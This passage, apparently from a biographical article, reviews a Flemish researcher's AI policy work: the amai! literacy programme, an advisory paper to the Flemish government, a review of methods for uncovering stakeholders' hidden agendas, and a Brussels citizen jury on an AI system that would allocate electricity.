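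The programme also has trouble reaching the people who know least about AI. Duerinckx, Veeckman, Duysburgh and colleagues write in a case study of amai! that older people and those with little education or income are particularly likely to lack an understanding of AI. In 2024 the team began developing material for adults with low literacy. Vandermaesen's *Amai! Inclusive AI Education for the Digitally Vulnerable* is a frank account of this work from inside Scivil. The team at first overestimated the learners' digital skills and discovered that their teachers also needed a basic introduction to AI. After sitting in on classes in Antwerp, the team changed the lessons to start with a deepfake of the teacher, made with the teacher's consent, and introduce definitions later. Learners could have the deepfake say slightly controversial things.

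### What the figures measure

There is little solid evidence of how much difference the centre makes. *Useful AI information for the sector*, a list of links from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, places the centre first among its sources on AI literacy. This is some recognition from outside Flanders' own institutions, but it doesn't show what effect the centre has had.

Most of the available figures concern amai! and come from people who work on it. Vandermaesen reports more than 1,000 ideas from citizens and over 100 educators and volunteers reached. These numbers are respectable for a small programme, but they measure participation, not how many ideas led to an AI application that people still use or whether the learners became better at recognising deepfakes. Duerinckx, Bers and colleagues report that funded projects have struggled to find follow-up money, keep partners involved and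 secure a lasting place in policy or practice.

Download figures for the AI Act tools would have a similar limitation. Researchers would learn more by asking a sample of users some months later what they had changed, and by having a lawyer check whether they had classified their systems correctly.

### Other current roles

Heyman also belongs to FARI, which VUB and the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) founded together to work on AI, data and robotics for the common good. FARI lists him under data science, ethics, law, social sciences and interaction with humans. He has taught at both universities, on subjects including privacy, online marketing and research methods.

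His other projects on VUB's portal are mostly about helping organisations use digital technology. He is a co-promoter, with A. Nowé, of sustAIn.brussels 2, which aims to advance Brussels' digital future with AI and other new technologies. G. Aerts leads the project, which runs from May 2026 to April 2029. Heyman has a larger role in DIGIT-ABLE, where he and A. Jacobs are promoters. It supports the digital transition of social enterprises and ends in March 2027. He is also one of thirteen co-promoters of SHALGO, a programme under P. Ballon that helps put social research on algorithmic systems to practical use and runs until the end of 2028.

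## Research and public positions on AI

Heyman's broadest text on AI is *AI in Vlaanderen* ("AI in Flanders"), which describes where AI came from and advises the Flemish government on what to do about it. He signed it with Bart De Moor, Maarten De Vos and Celine Vens of KU Leuven and Ann Nowé, who, like Heyman, is at VUB. All five had a part in the Flemish AI plan, so they were advising the government on a programme they belonged to.

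The paper is undated. Its report number, 23-30, suggests 2023, but its newest dated source is from July 2022, and it doesn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. The five probably wrote most of it in the second half of 2022.

### AI as a system technology

The paper calls AI a "system technology", one that affects every part of society and keeps developing. Earlier examples are energy, information technology and biotechnology. The Dutch government's scientific council had used the term in a 2021 report on AI, and the paper treats the report's recommendations as equally applicable to Flanders.

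Each system technology builds on earlier ones. Steam engines led scientists to work out thermodynamics, which led to better engines. Quantum theory made the transistor possible, and transistors made the computers on which AI depends. Theory often came after the technology. James Watt improved the steam engine long before anyone could explain its thermodynamics, and people are now building AI without understanding intelligence.

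The paper also breaks intelligence into simpler parts. Termites build air-conditioned towers because the designs that failed died out through evolution. A dog learns to fetch a stick through reward. Watt's governor, a pair of spinning balls on a steam engine, uses feedback to keep the engine's speed steady, and nobody would call it intelligent. The authors draw some of AI's main ingredients from these cases: learning, minimising a quantity such as energy, and automation. They add the ability to handle very large amounts of data.

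They hoped this history would temper expectations of AI, which they considered far too high. They wrote that "we are still nowhere" and that a newborn foal was many times more intelligent than the most advanced Tesla. In their view, language models and programs that turned a family photo into a Van Gogh were a surprising new kind of automation. They took a similar view of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that had worked out the structure of about 200 million proteins, although they agreed that people could never have done this themselves. They suggested the name "assisted intelligence" for technology that supports human decisions and takes over tedious work.

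These judgements date from 2022. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that specialists had been unable to prove for decades. In an undated concept note from the Vlaams Parlement, the Flemish parliament, politicians warn that Flanders is unprepared for AI agents, autonomous systems and the development of artificial general intelligence.

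The argument had a weakness even in 2022. AI's three centuries of roots are little help in predicting how fast it will improve in the next five years, and the paper also claimed that system technologies increasingly speed each other up. Calling AlphaFold automation doesn't make its effects smaller either, and the paper predicted that AlphaFold would revolutionise the development of new therapies.

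### The advice to the Flemish government

Most of the paper's six recommendations don't depend on how capable AI is. The authors want the government to fund curiosity-driven research steadily and to keep supporting programmes that researchers start themselves, under five-year agreements with performance criteria. They cite the success of Flemish institutes such as imec as evidence. They advise Flanders to choose niches such as hospital care, ports and electricity grids, and to stop lamenting that it has no Google. They propose a Flemish council to follow new technologies and estimate their effects, which is if anything more useful when AI advances quickly.

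The advice on work has aged less well. According to a survey the authors cite, only a quarter of Flemish companies used AI, and the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge and skills. Regulation seemed to play a fairly small part. The authors recommend lifelong learning, with "subscriptions" to education in place of a single diploma, and call the ability to learn new skills the best guarantee for employees whose jobs disappear. They argue that machines create jobs as well as destroy them. Banks, for example, need fewer counter clerks, but somebody has to develop the software. AI now writes a good deal of software, so that replacement job is less secure than it looked. Training may still be the best help for these employees, but it offers less security than the authors thought.

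De Moor and colleagues' most contentious proposal is to include the medical data of every patient who doesn't object, the rule Belgian law applies to organ donation. They complain that Europe sometimes tries so hard to be the best pupil in regulation that it prevents the full use of AI. A system for diagnosing cancer has to learn from large populations, they say, but the GDPR, among other things, has made sharing patients' data almost impossible. Few people volunteer their data when they have to opt in.

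In 2015 Heyman and his co-authors had concluded that Facebook's opt-out from tracking for advertising did not amount to valid consent. The two positions are compatible, because a parliament can decide that cancer research justifies a default that an advertising company may not choose for itself. But the earlier objection, that not opting out is weak evidence of consent when people don't know what is happening to their data, applies to patients too. De Moor and colleagues describe citizens as often poorly informed. They insist that privacy and anonymity must be guaranteed and say that adequate technical solutions exist. That claim is too confident, since a rare diagnosis, an age and a hospital may be enough to identify somebody in a file without names. It is also unclear from the paper which of the five proposed the opt-out, so it is poor evidence that Heyman had changed his mind about consent.

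### Who shapes AI policy, and why

*Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024), published in *Data & Policy* in November 2024, examines how researchers can find out what people want when they try to influence AI rules. Frederic Heymans works at the Knowledge Centre and is writing a doctorate on how digital policy frameworks work in practice, according to imec-SMIT (*Frederic Heymans*). According to the article's statement of contributions, both men developed the idea and wrote the text, and Heymans alone did the search and analysis.

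Heymans and Heyman start from the familiar complaint that AI guidelines are often too abstract to apply and that some organisations adopt them for show, which critics call "ethics washing". Other researchers had alleged political motives behind such documents but had no solid method for demonstrating them, so the two looked for methods that might work.

They chose a scoping study, a type of review that maps what researchers have done in a field. Heymans searched Scopus, the ACM Digital Library, JSTOR and Google Scholar for terms such as "stakeholder strategies" and "hidden agendas". He also used the AI literature search tools Elicit, Connected Papers and SciSpace. He kept relevant journal articles and reports that were available in English and in full. The review covers 27 studies and sorts its findings into academic disciplines, theoretical frameworks and analytical methods. Many of the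 studies come from other policy areas, such as Dutch youth services, Australian housing and French welfare.

Two of the frameworks come from the political scientist Allan McConnell. One breaks a suspected hidden agenda into questions: who is hiding something, what, from whom, by what means, and with what consequences. The other concerns "placebo policies", which treat the symptoms of a problem so that a government looks active while the causes remain. Heymans and Heyman think the second would be useful for studying AI rules on fairness and transparency.

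A trade association might publicly ask for flexible AI guidelines because the technology changes quickly, while privately hoping to delay a law. Content analysis would classify and count the reasons in its position papers, and discourse analysis would examine how the papers frame the problem, but neither would reliably uncover the private hope. An ethnographer who sat in on the association's meetings for a year might hear about it, and Heymans and Heyman consider ethnography the most promising method. However, they found only one study that had used it on hidden agendas, a 1997 article about an information system in mental health care. Access is difficult because an association with something to hide has good reason to keep the ethnographer out.

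The review's main finding is that researchers have studied what stakeholders say far more than what they intend. The review acknowledges that it describes the methods only briefly and that somebody still has to test whether they suit innovation policy. Its search terms also favoured studies by researchers who already suspected concealment. The review therefore suggests possible research but is weak evidence of how often companies hide their motives.

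Heymans and Heyman take a position on who has power, using a classification by the policy scholars Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram, who sort groups by their power and public image. Large technology companies and established research institutions have a lot of power and a good image, which helps them shape policy. Small companies have a good image but little power, so they may receive encouragement but too little money. Marginalised communities and ordinary citizens have very little influence, even though AI may harm them.

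The two also worked together on a 54-page report for the Flemish government, which VUB lists as *Een waardenkader en implementatiestrategie voor digitale transformatie in de cultuursector* ("A values framework and implementation strategy for digital transformation in the cultural sector") and dates 31 March 2026. The timing fits a change in cultural policy. According to the Vlaamse overheid, the Flemish public administration, a decree gives three organisations, Cultuurconnect, meemoo and publiq, a central role in the sector's digital transformation. They are meant to reach the whole cultural field as a network, and their agreements with the government run for five years from 2026, up from two. Because the report combines values with a strategy for applying them, it addresses, at least in principle, the complaint about abstract guidelines. A museum that commits to accessible digital collections,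 for example, still has to decide who will write the image descriptions and who will pay for them.

### Cards for designing with users

Heyman's other research on AI involves people while a system is still being developed. With Ana Pop Stefanija, J. van Belle and W. Laenens, he produced the Human-AI Collaboration Cards for PEER, an EU project on AI for problems that require a series of decisions, such as planning a route. The cards represent parts of an AI system, which future users can use as design material during a session. imec-SMIT's *[PEER PROJECT] WP2's Human-AI Collaboration Cards* (2024) describes the aim as defining requirements for how people and the planned system should work together.

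Delivery drivers in such a workshop might discuss the part that proposes a route. They could decide whether it should offer one route or three, what reasons it should give, and who makes the final decision when a driver knows that a street is closed. The developers would then have a list of the drivers' requirements.

PEER's purpose limits what users can decide. The project addresses barriers to accepting AI and is developing an "AI acceptance index", according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a summary in the European Commission's research database. Drivers can influence how they will work with the system, but others have already decided to develop it.

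### A citizen jury on electricity

In a talk on 11 June 2025, "Let people decide", Pop Stefanija and Heyman presented the citizen jury as a tool for making and negotiating technology with the public. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026), an article they submitted three weeks later, is probably the fuller version. It contrasts "vertical" AI ethics, in which experts write general principles, with "horizontal" AI ethics, in which the people a system would affect discuss a particular case.

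Their case was a hypothetical AI system that would decide who gets electricity during a brownout, a shortage in which the grid can't supply every household in Brussels. The system had no dataset, model or deployment plan.

About 100 residents volunteered, and an algorithm randomly selected 20 of them in proportions meant to reflect the population of Brussels. The jury met for eight hours on each of three Saturdays. An outside organisation ran the sessions so that the researchers wouldn't steer them. The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar and took home a folder of plain-language material. They listed the households that a shortage might affect and the values at stake. They also wrote short stories about a good or bad future with the system and illustrated them with the image generator DALL-E. In one exercise, they had to choose which of two fictional households should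 have priority.

In *Ana Pop Stefanija*, an interview for FARI, Rogliano and Pop Stefanija report that the jurors identified 29 types of household and prioritised five. The jurors also agreed on seven principles, including that the system must meet everyone's primary needs, redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people, and take users' objections into account. It must also check a person's situation before cutting off their supply, which could save the life of someone on a home ventilator that isn't recorded in any database.

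Pop Stefanija and Heyman assess the jury by two standards. The first is epistemic justice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for treating people fairly as sources of knowledge. Injustice occurs when prejudice leads listeners to discount what someone says, or when people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. The jury did fairly well by this standard because it included people without expertise and gave them time to learn. The second standard is whether the jury's results can change the technology or are merely statements of good intentions.

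They also analyse the jury as if it were a designed object. A jury makes some kinds of discussion easy and others difficult, just as large plates encourage overeating. This is useful because it draws attention to the organisers' choices, including which questions they kept off the agenda.

### The question the jurors could not discuss

Early in the planning, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should distribute electricity at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary, [or] desirable to use". Critics of participation often object that it comes too late. This jury met before anyone had built the system, but the most important question, whether to use AI, was already closed to discussion.

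Pop Stefanija and Heyman report the complaint themselves and largely accept it. They explain that the focus had to be narrower because the research project was about AI, and they warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers use people's involvement to legitimise aims they have already set. This explains the restriction but doesn't justify it, because the project was meant to find out where citizens drew their red lines, and a jury's rejection of the whole idea would have been a valuable answer.

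The jurors' attempt to choose between two households turned into a difficult discussion of solidarity and vulnerability. They implicitly concluded that some dilemmas might be too complex for AI to resolve.

The jury's principles weren't binding either. Pop Stefanija and Heyman note the irony that the list resembled the abstract lists experts write. Jurors had repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but the researchers couldn't tell them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman suggest that a jury on a more mature technology might work better.

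A jury held after the system was built would probably produce more concrete advice, but by then somebody would have paid for the system and would be reluctant to abandon it. Technology scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, and hardest to change once people do. One jury could consider whether to build the system and another could examine a prototype, but this would be slow, since the Brussels jury took about nine months from preparation to final report.

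In the FARI interview, Pop Stefanija suggested a permanent citizen jury on AI to inform policy and the development of technology. Such a body might be able to choose its own questions. The government would still need to commit to responding, or what happened to the seven principles could happen to the jury's advice.

Attendance was another problem. Of the 20 people selected, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. All of them had volunteered, and some already had an interest in AI or civic participation. Nine such people can raise points that experts miss, but their views can't show what people across Brussels want. Pop Stefanija's remark that the jury revealed strong support among people in Brussels therefore overstates the evidence.

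In *Participatory to what end*, Fassbender and Henderson (2024) reviewed the literature on data projects and found no agreed definition of participation, which makes it harder for organisers to tell people what to expect. The Brussels organisers could have avoided part of the problem by telling volunteers that they would advise on how the system should work but not discuss whether to build it, and that nobody had promised to follow their advice. The people running amai! need to be similarly open with participants, since the programme can fund only AI projects.

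### Heyman's own views

Heyman's own opinions on AI are hard to isolate from these joint texts. The FARI interview about the jury gives only Pop Stefanija's answers. VUB lists a talk that she and Heyman gave in January 2024 on how AI hype affects people's understanding of the technology. The subject overlaps with the call for lower expectations in *AI in Vlaanderen*, but that doesn't show that he shared his co-authors' judgement of what AI could do.

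*AI in Vlaanderen*, the 2024 review and the jury article do not discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so Heyman's view on this can't be inferred from them. The closest passage is in *AI in Vlaanderen*, where De Moor and colleagues expect a geopolitical arms race in AI and cybersecurity, if one isn't already under way. They want a public and parliamentary debate about Flanders' position and consider it naive for the region to just say it won't take part. They also recommend Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping advanced AI under human control, but only as general reading on the state of AI.
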